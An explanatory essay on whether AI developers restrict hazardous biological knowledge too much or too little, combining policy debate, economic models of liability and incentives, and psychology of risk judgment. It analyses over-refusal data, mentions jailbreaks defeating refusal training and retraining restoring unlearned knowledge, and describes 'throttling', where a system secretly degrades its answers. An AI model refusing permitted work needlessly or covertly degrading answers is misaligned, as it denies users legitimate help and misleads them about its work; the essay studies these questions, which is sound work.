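# Does unequal measurement make AI developers restrict hazardous knowledge too much or too little?

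## The choice developers face and the two opposed predictions

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The text includes much of published science, a small part of which could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have to decide how much of this hazardous knowledge a model may hold and with whom it may share it. Any step that stops a model from holding or sharing such knowledge is a knowledge restriction.

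Developers deciding what to block can count the customers who complain about a blocked question, but not the experiments that nobody ran because of the block or the attacks that someone is preparing with a model's help. This is a measurability asymmetry, meaning that some harms of a decision are counted and others are not. Some critics expect this to cause over-restriction, where developers block more than would be best for society with every harm and benefit counted. Others expect under-restriction, where developers block less than that.

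### The same step in a vaccine and in a weapon

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two examples of dual-use knowledge, which people can use for both beneficial and harmful purposes. One is knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and someone who wanted to release it would have to grow it too. The other is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

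The wording of a request often does not reveal the user's purpose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The person asking might be a student, a vaccine designer, or someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. The answer is the same for all three, and a system that sees only the conversation cannot reliably check who is asking or why. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful project into a series of questions that each look innocent alone.

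Any system that decides which requests to answer will make two kinds of mistakes. It will block or refuse some harmless requests (false refusals) and answer some harmful ones (missed harms). Developers can reduce both by improving the system's ability to tell the requests apart, but if that ability stays fixed, they can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. A developer with a crude system may therefore block thousands of harmless questions and still have drawn the line in the best place the system allows.

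### Forms of knowledge restriction

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has published a taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. Some of these safeguards limit what the model knows. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the training text. In unlearning, the developer alters a trained model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge. But filtering can also remove useful biology, and a model can sometimes infer the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains. A modest amount of retraining can restore unlearned knowledge.

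Other restrictions leave the knowledge in the model and control its release. Refusal training teaches the model to decline hazardous requests, though users sometimes get around it with prompts designed to defeat it (jailbreaks). A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as hazardous. Some developers add a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Access control limits who may use a model or one of its abilities, for instance to researchers who have proved their identity. The Forum also lists an experimental measure, throttling, in which the system slows down or degrades its answers without the user's knowledge.

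A user whose request is refused knows it was blocked and can complain, but if the developer filtered the training data instead, the user gets a poor answer and may attribute it to the model's ordinary limits. The same loss to research can therefore produce many complaints or none, depending on how the developer restricted the knowledge.

### Which costs anyone counts

The costs of restricting and of permitting both fall partly inside and partly outside the record.

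| | Counted costs | Uncounted costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricting knowledge** | Complaints, lost customers, false-refusal scores | Research never done |
| **Permitting knowledge** | Press stories, failed safety tests, government action | Undetected misuse, tail harm |

Users complain openly about restrictions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who in May 2026 described a "daily experience" of frustration when using frontier AI for bioengineering. Anthropic lost a customer when a researcher on genomic language models wrote, on the page of Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, that they would not even try to talk to Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic released in June 2026. Complaints can also lead to quick changes. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using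 Claude* (2026) notes that an outcry led Anthropic to make a hidden restriction on help with AI development visible within days of the model's release. Several research groups also now publish false-refusal scores, so a developer can compare its own score with its competitors'.

Research that is never done leaves no comparable record. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, draws on expert interviews which suggest that safeguards often restrict benevolent use. Interviews can establish that projects are blocked, but not how many of them would have worked or how many patients would have benefited.

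Government action is the most conspicuous measurable consequence developers face for permitting hazardous knowledge. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The order stood until 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a possible way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The case therefore shows how severe the consequences of permitting hazardous knowledge can be in general, but it is weak evidence about biology. A failed safety test, in which testers get hazardous answers out of a model, is a milder consequence that also has a date and a number attached.

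Misuse is much harder to count, even when a developer finds something. In 2026, Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research and who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company does not know whether they were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases in the company's September report. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Tail harm is a very unlikely and very large harm, such as an engineered epidemic. The number of recorded cases will stay at zero until one happens, whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

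### The case that developers restrict too much

This argument began as a criticism of drug regulators. The public blames the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, but if it delays a good drug, patients die without learning that a treatment could have saved them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and concludes that the agency is too cautious. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, applied the phrase to AI companies in a 2025 essay excerpted in lennxa's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*.

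After the release of Fable 5, an anonymous biologist argued against restrictions on biology in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so being able to imagine a catastrophe does not justify a restriction. Anyone who wants one must show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad for this technology. The biologist thinks no one has shown this for current models, and complains that outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims of danger. The post also argues that the technology could save millions of lives, and that because abilities grow gradually, society has time to respond to real evidence instead of "vivid fantasy".

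According to the same post, intelligence alone cannot speed up drug discovery very much, because researchers still have to sample slowly from real-world biology. If that is right, blocking a model's help causes fewer deaths than the closing claim suggests. But the same limit would also reduce the uplift to an attacker, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, so the point does not settle the dispute.

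A larger problem with the FDA analogy is that the FDA loses no revenue when it delays a drug, while a developer that blocks a biologist may lose a paying customer. The opposing argument starts from that possible loss.

### The case that developers restrict too little

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that people who want to kill at random have mostly lacked the skill to make a biological weapon, while people with the skill have mostly lacked the motive. He argues that a model that can walk an average person through the process removes that protection, so one person with the motive would be enough, even if that motive is extremely rare.

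Protection, on the other hand, costs money every day. Amodei estimates that the classifiers that block bioweapon-related output account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some Anthropic models. Not every developer uses them, and no law requires them. A developer that removed them would save money at once, while the victims of any later epidemic would mostly be strangers to the company. Amodei fears a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies drop their classifiers to undercut each other. He calls this "a classic negative externalities problem", meaning that the costs fall on people other than the one who decides.

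A reader's comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional makes the argument about measurement. When a model lacks some ability, dissatisfied customers give the developer a clear signal and a strong motive to fix it. When a model has a safety weakness, there may be no clear signal, and lawsuits and public outcry work much more slowly than changes in closely monitored revenue. The commenter cites tobacco and leaded petrol, whose harms society took very long to address. The commenter did not fully endorse the argument, however, and noted that developers do not capture all the benefits of their work either. If a model helps a laboratory find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients, and the developer gets its usual fee. This gives the company a reason to restrict too much, which opposes the reason it has to restrict too little when others bear the harms.

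Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter, because Anthropic already pays for its classifiers and would gain if its rivals had to pay for them too. Anthropic pays voluntarily, which we would not expect if developers were simply cutting costs.

### What would tell the two views apart

The two arguments compare different parts of the table. Those who expect over-restriction weigh press stories, failed safety tests and government action against research never done, and conclude that developers will act mainly on fear of a visible scandal. Those who expect under-restriction weigh complaints, lost customers and false-refusal scores against undetected misuse and rare but severe harm, and conclude that developers will act mainly on the numbers they see every day. Both comparisons are reasonable, but each leaves out half of the table.

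Tail harm, such as an engineered epidemic, is easy to picture but cannot be counted before it happens. Developers will therefore give it too much weight if they decide mainly by what they can picture, and too little if they decide mainly by what they have measured. Experiments on judgment would support the over-restriction view if they showed that people give rare disasters too much weight when someone describes them vividly, and the under-restriction view if they showed that people come to neglect a disaster after a long run of days without one.

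Company decisions offer another test. The over-restriction view predicts that developers will tighten restrictions after an alarming story appears or officials step in, even if nobody has learned anything new about the actual risk, and will keep them tight as evidence builds up that the blocked requests were harmless. The under-restriction view predicts that developers will loosen restrictions when complaints pile up or a competitor releases a more permissive model, without checking how many more harmful requests get through. A drop in refusals after complaints doesn't by itself support the under-restriction view, because the developer may have built a more accurate classifier that reduces false refusals without missing any more harmful requests.

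Trials with human participants can show how serious each mistake would be. If novices with an unrestricted model do no better at hazardous laboratory work than novices with a search engine, broad restrictions add little safety, which supports the prediction that developers restrict too much. If the model helps novices a great deal, every missed harm would be more serious. Evidence about how much research restrictions prevent, and how valuable that research is, would help show the harm of restricting too much. The answer may also differ between companies, with one developer restricting too much and another too little.

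### Why a high refusal rate proves little

How often a model refuses biology questions can't settle whether developers restrict too much or too little, because the rate depends first of all on the questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 test prompts for *BioTIER*. They think a model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144. A model that followed their recommendations perfectly would refuse 73% of the prompts. A model that refused all 144 harmless prompts and 254 of the hazardous ones would also refuse 73%, but it would wrongly refuse 144 harmless prompts and answer 144 hazardous ones.

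A better measure is Youden's J, the share of hazardous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. It equals 1 for the perfect model in this example and about −0.36 for the other. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design requests. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Even J depends on the testers' judgment of what a model ought to refuse. One of the dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein could be the start of an antidote.

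The kind of false refusal also matters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the harmless prompts refused by overly cautious models were mostly closely related to dangerous topics, and seldom concerned plainly benign biology. Anthropic describes a similar, deliberate safety margin, in which its classifier blocks content that is very likely harmless. Anthropic explained in August that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false refusals, because misuse could be catastrophic. Whether that was too much depends on how many false refusals are acceptable to avoid missing one harmful request, which is a question for economic theory. False refusals also vary in how much they harm users, since a user whose request falls back to a slightly weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer.

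There is also no agreed standard for judging the refusal rate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes the acceptable level of dual-use risk as "a sliding scale set by human values and governance norms", and the same standard should not apply to a consumer chatbot open to everyone and a platform for verified scientists. A refusal rate of 40% could be far too high for the scientists' platform but too low for the chatbot if most of the chatbot's questions were dangerous.

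## What economic theory predicts

Economists compare the expected harm from answering a question with the expected benefit lost by refusing it. This comparison gives an exact rule for when to block an answer, and so for how many harmless questions a developer should refuse to avoid answering one that leads to disaster. The rule also shows how far a developer goes wrong if it counts only part of the benefit or only part of the harm.

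### The rule for blocking

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to answer a certain kind of request. Let p be the chance that an answer leads to harm, B the value to society of a harmless answer, and H the harm that blocking would avert. Answering has an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH. The developer should block when the expected harm is larger, which happens when

p > B / (B + H)

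If a harmless answer is worth $20 and the harm would be $10 billion, refusing breaks even when the probability of harm is about 2 in a billion. Both dollar figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either. At that threshold, refusing 500 million harmless requests loses $10 billion of benefit, as much as the one disaster it prevents. A very large number of false refusals can therefore be worthwhile if the harm is large enough.

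The chance p that an answer leads to harm is much smaller than the chance that the user has bad intentions. If one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question wants to build a weapon, and one in 10,000 of those would succeed because of the answer, then p is 1 in a billion, and the developer should answer. With the same users but more uplift, so that one in 1,000 would succeed, p is 10 in a billion, and the developer should block the answer.

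A fallback model lowers the threshold for blocking. If a weaker model can still give the user an answer worth $15, blocking the stronger one loses only $5, and the threshold drops to 0.5 in a billion. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify blocking more, as long as the weaker model gives attackers no useful help.

In practice a developer neither receives all of the benefit nor bears all of the harm. Let b be the share of the benefit that it counts when it decides, and h the share of the harm. These shares include money, reputation and any concern its staff have for other people. The developer then blocks when

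p > bB / (bB + hH)

When p is small, this threshold is roughly b/h times the right one. The developer is too strict if h is greater than b, and too loose if b is greater than h. A developer that counts only 5% of both the benefit and the harm sets the right threshold, because the two errors cancel.

In the illustrative case, a developer with b = 0.05 counts $1 of the $20 benefit. If h = 0.01, it counts $100 million of the $10 billion harm, so its threshold is 10 in a billion. It tolerates five times the right amount of risk and answers requests it should block. If h = 0.2, it counts $2 billion of the harm, so its threshold is 0.5 in a billion. It tolerates a quarter of the right amount of risk and blocks requests it should answer. The developer counts the same benefit in both cases, so even if we know it captures only a small part of the benefit, we can't determine the direction of its error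 without knowing h.

### When the same help is available elsewhere

H is the harm that blocking would prevent, which may be much less than the harm an attack would do. If nine in ten blocked attackers would find equally good help in a textbook or from a rival's model, H falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the right threshold rises to 20 in a billion.

But researchers can look elsewhere too. If nine in ten of them would also find the answer, a refusal costs society only $2 on average, and the threshold returns to 2 in a billion. Other sources of help therefore justify a looser policy only if attackers can replace the model more easily than researchers can. The opposite could also be true, because a biologist at a university can ask a colleague, while a novice planning an attack probably has no expert to ask and good reason to avoid one.

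The developer's own losses don't shrink in the same way. If a customer gets the answer from a rival, society loses almost nothing, but the developer may lose the whole subscription. The developer's b can then be greater than 1. Likewise, an attacker's use of its model would damage the developer's reputation even if the attacker could easily have used another model, which raises h.

When several companies sell equally capable models, each can reason that blocking alone would avert very little harm, so they all answer. If they all blocked, they would avert the full $10 billion.

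### Why work moves to what is measured

The argument that developers neglect whatever they can't measure has a formal basis in the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

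In the core of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker's pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus for the measured result. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it. With any bonus, only effort on the measured task raises the worker's pay, so the worker puts all their effort into that task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work willingly without a bonus. A worker on a fixed wage does that much and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. If one task is essential but can't be measured, a fixed wage is therefore better than any bonus, even when the other task is measured reliably and the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay renovators a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would lead renovators to neglect courtesy and attention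 to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract.

The tasks may also compete only partly, so that an extra hour of measured work displaces less than an hour of unmeasured work. In that case, if the measure has no random error, the best bonus equals the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour of measured work is worth $10 and displaces 0.8 hours of unmeasured work worth $15 an hour. The displaced work is worth $12, so the best bonus is minus $2 an hour, meaning the employer should penalize measured work even though it is useful.

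An AI company could make this mistake in either direction, depending on which measures it rewards. If managers reward the safety-classifier team for reducing complaints and false-refusal scores, the team will neglect misuse that nobody detects, and the company will restrict too little. If they reward the team for passing safety tests, it will neglect the research that refusals prevent, and the company will restrict too much.

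One remedy in the 1991 paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This would work for many jobs at an AI company, such as sales and the investigation of misuse, but a classifier's threshold is a single setting and someone has to choose it. Another remedy is to restrict what workers may do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom argue employers often do when they can't measure performance well enough to reward it. A company could forbid its product staff to loosen a biology classifier, however many complaints they receive. That would prevent the classifier from becoming too loose, but a classifier that started out too strict would stay that way.

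In another part of the model, however, a worker who owns an asset looks after it even though no one can measure how its value changes, because the owner gains or loses by the change. A developer owns its reputation in this sense, so it has reason to protect it even without a monthly score, but it doesn't own public health. Poor measurement therefore does most damage when the unmeasured harm also falls on someone else.

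### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

A company may ignore part of a harm even when it can measure all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay a court's judgment in full for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with liability of $100,000 the same as one with liability of $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

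The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents. A risk-neutral firm that is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for all the harm it might cause, minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss of its own assets. It therefore takes too little care, and it may also enter a business it should stay out of.

Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of harm. Suppose extra inspections cost $1.5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The inspections save society $5 million a year in expected harm, so the utility should carry them out. But they save the utility only $1 million a year, because it can lose no more than its $200 million. If it is liable for every accident, it will skip the inspections. In the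 blocking rule, this utility's h is 0.2.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies this to AI, arguing that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe as large as the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes a similar example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses a model from Anthropic, then worth $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage. Even if a court took the whole company, its value would cover only 16% of that damage, and only 5% of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic.

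Most harms would be smaller than that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed to raise new money. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and Ball's figure a year later is more than 13 times as high. A company worth that much could probably pay for the $10 billion disaster in the illustrative example. The judgment-proof problem is therefore severe for small developers and for the very largest harms, but much less so when a large developer causes harm in the billions.

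A developer can't lose more in court than its assets, and it will expect to lose less if victims are unlikely to prove that its model helped the attacker. But it may also lose customers or face government penalties without a court case, so limited assets don't by themselves show that h is low.

### Competition between developers

In the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears, each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Friedman makes a similar argument about safety spending. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on humanoid robots and AI until he realised others would build them anyway.

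In a simple example with invented figures, two equal developers each earn $100 million a year from biology customers when they are equally strict. If only one loosens its restrictions, it takes $20 million of sales from the other. If one or both are loose, the expected harm from misuse is $100 million a year. A developer that is loose alone counts a share h of that harm in its decisions. If both are loose, each counts the same share of $50 million, half the harm.

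When h = 0.01, a developer that loosens while its rival is strict earns $120 million and counts $1 million of harm, which leaves it with $119 million instead of $100 million. If its rival is loose, loosening leaves it with $99.5 million instead of $80 million. Each developer therefore loosens whatever the other does, and both end up with $99.5 million. That is only $0.5 million less than each would have had if both had stayed strict, but other people bear $99 million of expected harm.

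The result changes if developers count more of the harm. When h is above 0.4, each developer prefers to stay strict even if its rival is loose. When h is between 0.2 and 0.4, each prefers to match the other, so both may be strict or both may be loose. In that range, a credible promise by one developer to keep its restrictions could be enough to make the other keep its own.

Competition pushes developers to loosen restrictions in this example, but that may be better for society. If researchers gain more than $100 million a year from the extra answers, the developers were too strict at first and competition has corrected the mistake. A company dropping a restriction to match a rival is therefore weak evidence that developers restrict too little, unless we also know something about the value and danger of the answers it now gives.

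An AI disaster could also damage trust in every company in the industry, as Trout suggests by comparing it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Competitors would bear part of that damage, so each company has too little reason to protect the industry's reputation. This lowers h even for harms that fall within the industry.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

The judgment-proof problem and competition both suggest that h is small, but developers restrict too little only if h is smaller than b, and b is probably small too. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how much of the value of innovation goes to the innovators and how much passes to everyone else, mainly through lower prices. It uses data on productivity and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001.

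In Nordhaus's model, an innovation reduces the cost of making a product. The innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, which gradually shrinks as competitors copy the innovation. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the saving at first, and assumed that this share falls by about 20% a year. He estimated that they capture about 2.2% of an innovation's total value to society over its life, with other estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators capture very little of the value.

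If AI developers are similar, they ignore almost all the good their answers do. A developer that counted 2.2% of the benefit and 10% of the harm would tolerate less than a quarter of the right amount of risk. This is the strongest economic reason to expect developers to restrict too much, and it applies even if they are rational and don't fear scandal.

The figure is a rough guide at best. Econlib (2004) doubted that anyone should treat it as definitive, noting that total corporate profits are only 10% to 15% of the economy, so the share left for innovation was bound to look small. The figure is also an average, and Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new products while their patents last.

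More importantly, Nordhaus counts only profit above the normal return on an investment. A developer deciding whether to answer one more question has already paid to train the model, so it gains the price of the answer minus the small cost of computing it. That gain includes the normal return to investors, which Nordhaus leaves out, so b is probably higher than 2.2% for this decision. It may still be very low for the most valuable answers, such as one that leads to a cure, because the developer earns only its usual fee.

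*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its formal model of a single AI developer, the developer can release too much but never too little. The model assumes that the developer charges each household the full value that household expects from the product, so b is 1. It also assumes that the developer counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that it suffers that harm itself. If the developer suffers as much as one household in a population of a million, its h is about one in a million. Finally, the model assumes that the developer is at least as optimistic about the risks as everyone else.

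The result would not reverse if the developer captured only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the value, instead of all of it as in their model. With h at one in a million, the developer would still tolerate 22,000 times too much risk. It would restrict too much only if it expected to lose more from the harm, for example through a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or a government penalty. Their model of an unregulated developer leaves these out, but real developers face all of them.

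The table is based on Ball's example of a company worth $800 billion, assuming that its only concern is having to pay damages up to its full value. It shows the chance of having to pay at which the developer would restrict the right amount. The developer restricts too little if the real chance is lower and too much if it is higher. The 10% for b in the bottom row is an assumption, chosen because Nordhaus's figure is probably too low for this decision.

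| Share of benefit counted (b) | Harm of $5 trillion | Harm of $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 14% | 44% |
| 10% | 63% | Restricts too little even at 100% |

A developer that put its chance of having to pay at 30% would restrict too much in the top left case and too little in the other three. All the inputs are plausible, and nobody knows the real values well enough to choose between them, so theory alone can't show whether developers restrict too much or too little.

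The same developer could also refuse far too many questions that might embarrass it and still do too little about the worst dangers. A response that does $100,000 of harm but makes headlines might lose the company $1 million in sales, which gives an h of 10. For a $16 trillion pandemic, damages can't raise h above 0.05. Trout makes a similar distinction using a different argument, finding that market pressure already discourages frequent small accidents but is weakest for catastrophes that hit people outside the market.

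For rare disasters, h is also higher if people give vivid harms more weight than their probability justifies, or if governments penalise a company before anyone is hurt, as the US government did in June 2026.

### What liability, insurance and regulation would change

The usual economic remedy for a harm that falls on others is to make the company pay for all of it, which raises h to 1. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax equal to the actual harm would lead their developer to make the best decisions for society if it shares everyone else's beliefs about the risks. This result depends on the developer in their model also receiving the full benefit. In the illustrative example with b = 0.05, a developer with h = 0.01 tolerates five times the right amount of risk. Raising h to 1 would make it tolerate only a twentieth of the right amount, and the best value of h would be 0.05. Full liability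 would need a matching reward for benefits to others, such as a public subsidy for answers that help medical research.

Campaigners nevertheless want to increase liability for the worst harms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has drafted a model bill that compares advanced AI with other abnormally dangerous activities. Whoever carries out such an activity is strictly liable, which means they have to pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful and followed industry practice. Strict liability would make a developer more likely to have to pay, because victims would not have to prove carelessness, but it would not increase the assets the developer could pay with.

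Shavell found that a judgment-proof firm often takes more care under negligence, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability. If the utility skips the inspections, it has a 1% chance each year of losing $200 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Under negligence, it can avoid that liability entirely by spending $1.5 million on inspections, so it inspects. Under strict liability, it would still have to pay for accidents that happened despite the inspections, so it skips them.

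A negligence rule works only if a court can tell what proper care is. Without an agreed standard for refusals, a court might set it too high or too low. A developer that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may release a model whose remaining risks outweigh its benefits.

Insurance could solve part of the problem by turning a rare future loss into a regular premium. But a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance. In Shavell's example, when a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. If the law required them to buy it, they would have to weigh the full expected harm when deciding whether to engage in the risky activity at all.

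Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and adjust the premium. If it can't, the customer has even less to lose than without insurance and may take no care. Shavell notes that insurers can check safety devices more easily than staff behaviour. An insurer could probably test an AI company's classifier with sample questions, but would find it harder to judge how seriously the company treats a warning about a user.

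Very little of this insurance exists for catastrophes. Trout finds that existing policies usually exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a law requiring developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement and cites the mutual insurer that American nuclear operators already have.

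Catastrophe bonds could add to the money available. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that they could cover risks too extreme for ordinary insurers and push developers towards tougher safety standards. The bonds' prices would also give a public estimate of tail harm, though investors would have few past events on which to base it. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at $20 billion, which would pay for only 0.4% of a $5 trillion disaster.

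Under Friedman's proposal of shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. A formula would estimate that risk from figures such as computing power and revenue from AI. If a company with $200 billion caused a $1 trillion disaster, the others would owe the remaining $800 billion, though they might not have that much.

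The company that caused the disaster would still lose at most $200 billion, so its h would not rise. Friedman relies on the other companies to monitor it, share safety tools and agree on common practices. He accepts that companies might take more risks if others will pay, and suggests that the simplest safeguard is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. He adds that the scheme would do little if courts seldom held developers liable.

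Monitoring by competitors could make restrictions too strict, because it would add pressure to prevent harm but not to preserve useful answers. If one developer helps biologists find cures, its competitors gain nothing from the extra sales, but they would have to help pay for a catastrophe. They would therefore want it to block almost any request with some risk, and they might also win its frustrated customers.

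Regulators can also set restrictions directly. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first limit a risky model to a small group of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. This has an advantage over liability if the developer is too optimistic. A developer that thinks a disaster is ten times less likely than it really is will count only a tenth of the damages it can expect to owe, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. A direct limit works regardless of what the developer believes or whether it could pay. Chen and Hua also conclude that liability alone can't produce fully efficient research into reducing extreme AI risks, and that rules limiting those risks can do better.

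But the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model wants what is best for society and judges the risks by society's beliefs. A real regulator has its own version of b and h. It may be too strict, as critics say of the FDA, or too lenient if much of the harm would fall on people it doesn't answer to. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), governments spend too little on preventing human extinction partly because the benefits go largely to future generations and other countries. A regulator with either bias would impose it on every developer at once, whereas unregulated developers might make different mistakes from one another.

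## Experiments on how people judge vivid and rare harms

How much weight a developer gives to a disaster depends partly on how its staff judge risk. Some well-known psychology experiments seem to show that people give vivid catastrophes too much weight, while others show that people neglect rare harms. When researchers repeated several of these experiments with much larger groups, they did not find some of the original results again.

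### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, and tested this in a series of experiments with 877 participants. In one, they asked 152 people about five consonants, including R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words that begin with R are easier to think of than words with R in third place, and 105 of the 152 people wrongly judged that most of the five letters were more common at the start. In another experiment, people listened to a list of names in which the names of one sex were slightly fewer but more famous. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

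People make similar mistakes about causes of death. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on biases in judging global risks, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Participants knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but when they estimated the numbers, they greatly overestimated deaths from the rare causes.

The availability effect supports the view that developers restrict too much if their staff often hear about engineered epidemics, for instance in threat reports or films. But it affects how people judge any mistake they often hear about. A product manager who reads complaints from biologists every morning can easily recall false refusals, and may overestimate how much harm they do.

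Efendic (2021) replicated an earlier experiment in which people who read that a technology was very risky judged its benefits to be smaller, and people who read that it was very beneficial judged its risks to be smaller. Someone who has just read about bioweapons may therefore overestimate the harm from an answer and underestimate the research that a refusal would prevent, and both errors favor refusing. Someone who has just read about a new cure may make the opposite errors.

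### Frightening outcomes and their probability

People may respond to how bad a frightening outcome is and pay little attention to how likely it is, a tendency psychologists call probability neglect. A developer with this tendency could not follow the rule for blocking, because the rule depends on probability.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. Others answered the same question about losing $20. As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the typical payment rose from $1 to $18 for avoiding the loss of money, but only from $7 to $10 for avoiding the shock. The pattern was similar for prizes. People preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting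 either was very small.

Later tests cast doubt on both results. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell (2018) worked with a large team to repeat 28 published findings, including the choice between prizes. The team found a small difference in the opposite direction, according to the entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in a list of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science project.

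That test did not include the question about shocks, but *A shocking experiment* (2007) used real ones. People chose between lotteries whose outcomes were electric shocks, and they weighted the probabilities much as people in earlier studies had weighted the probability of losing money. Those studies had found that people give small probabilities too much weight. People may therefore worry too much about a small chance of a shock, but no more than they do about a small chance of losing money.

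*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better evidence for probability neglect. Forty students in Basel said how much they would pay, in Swiss francs, to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that each had some chance of causing a side effect. They also chose between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student would pay to avoid it.

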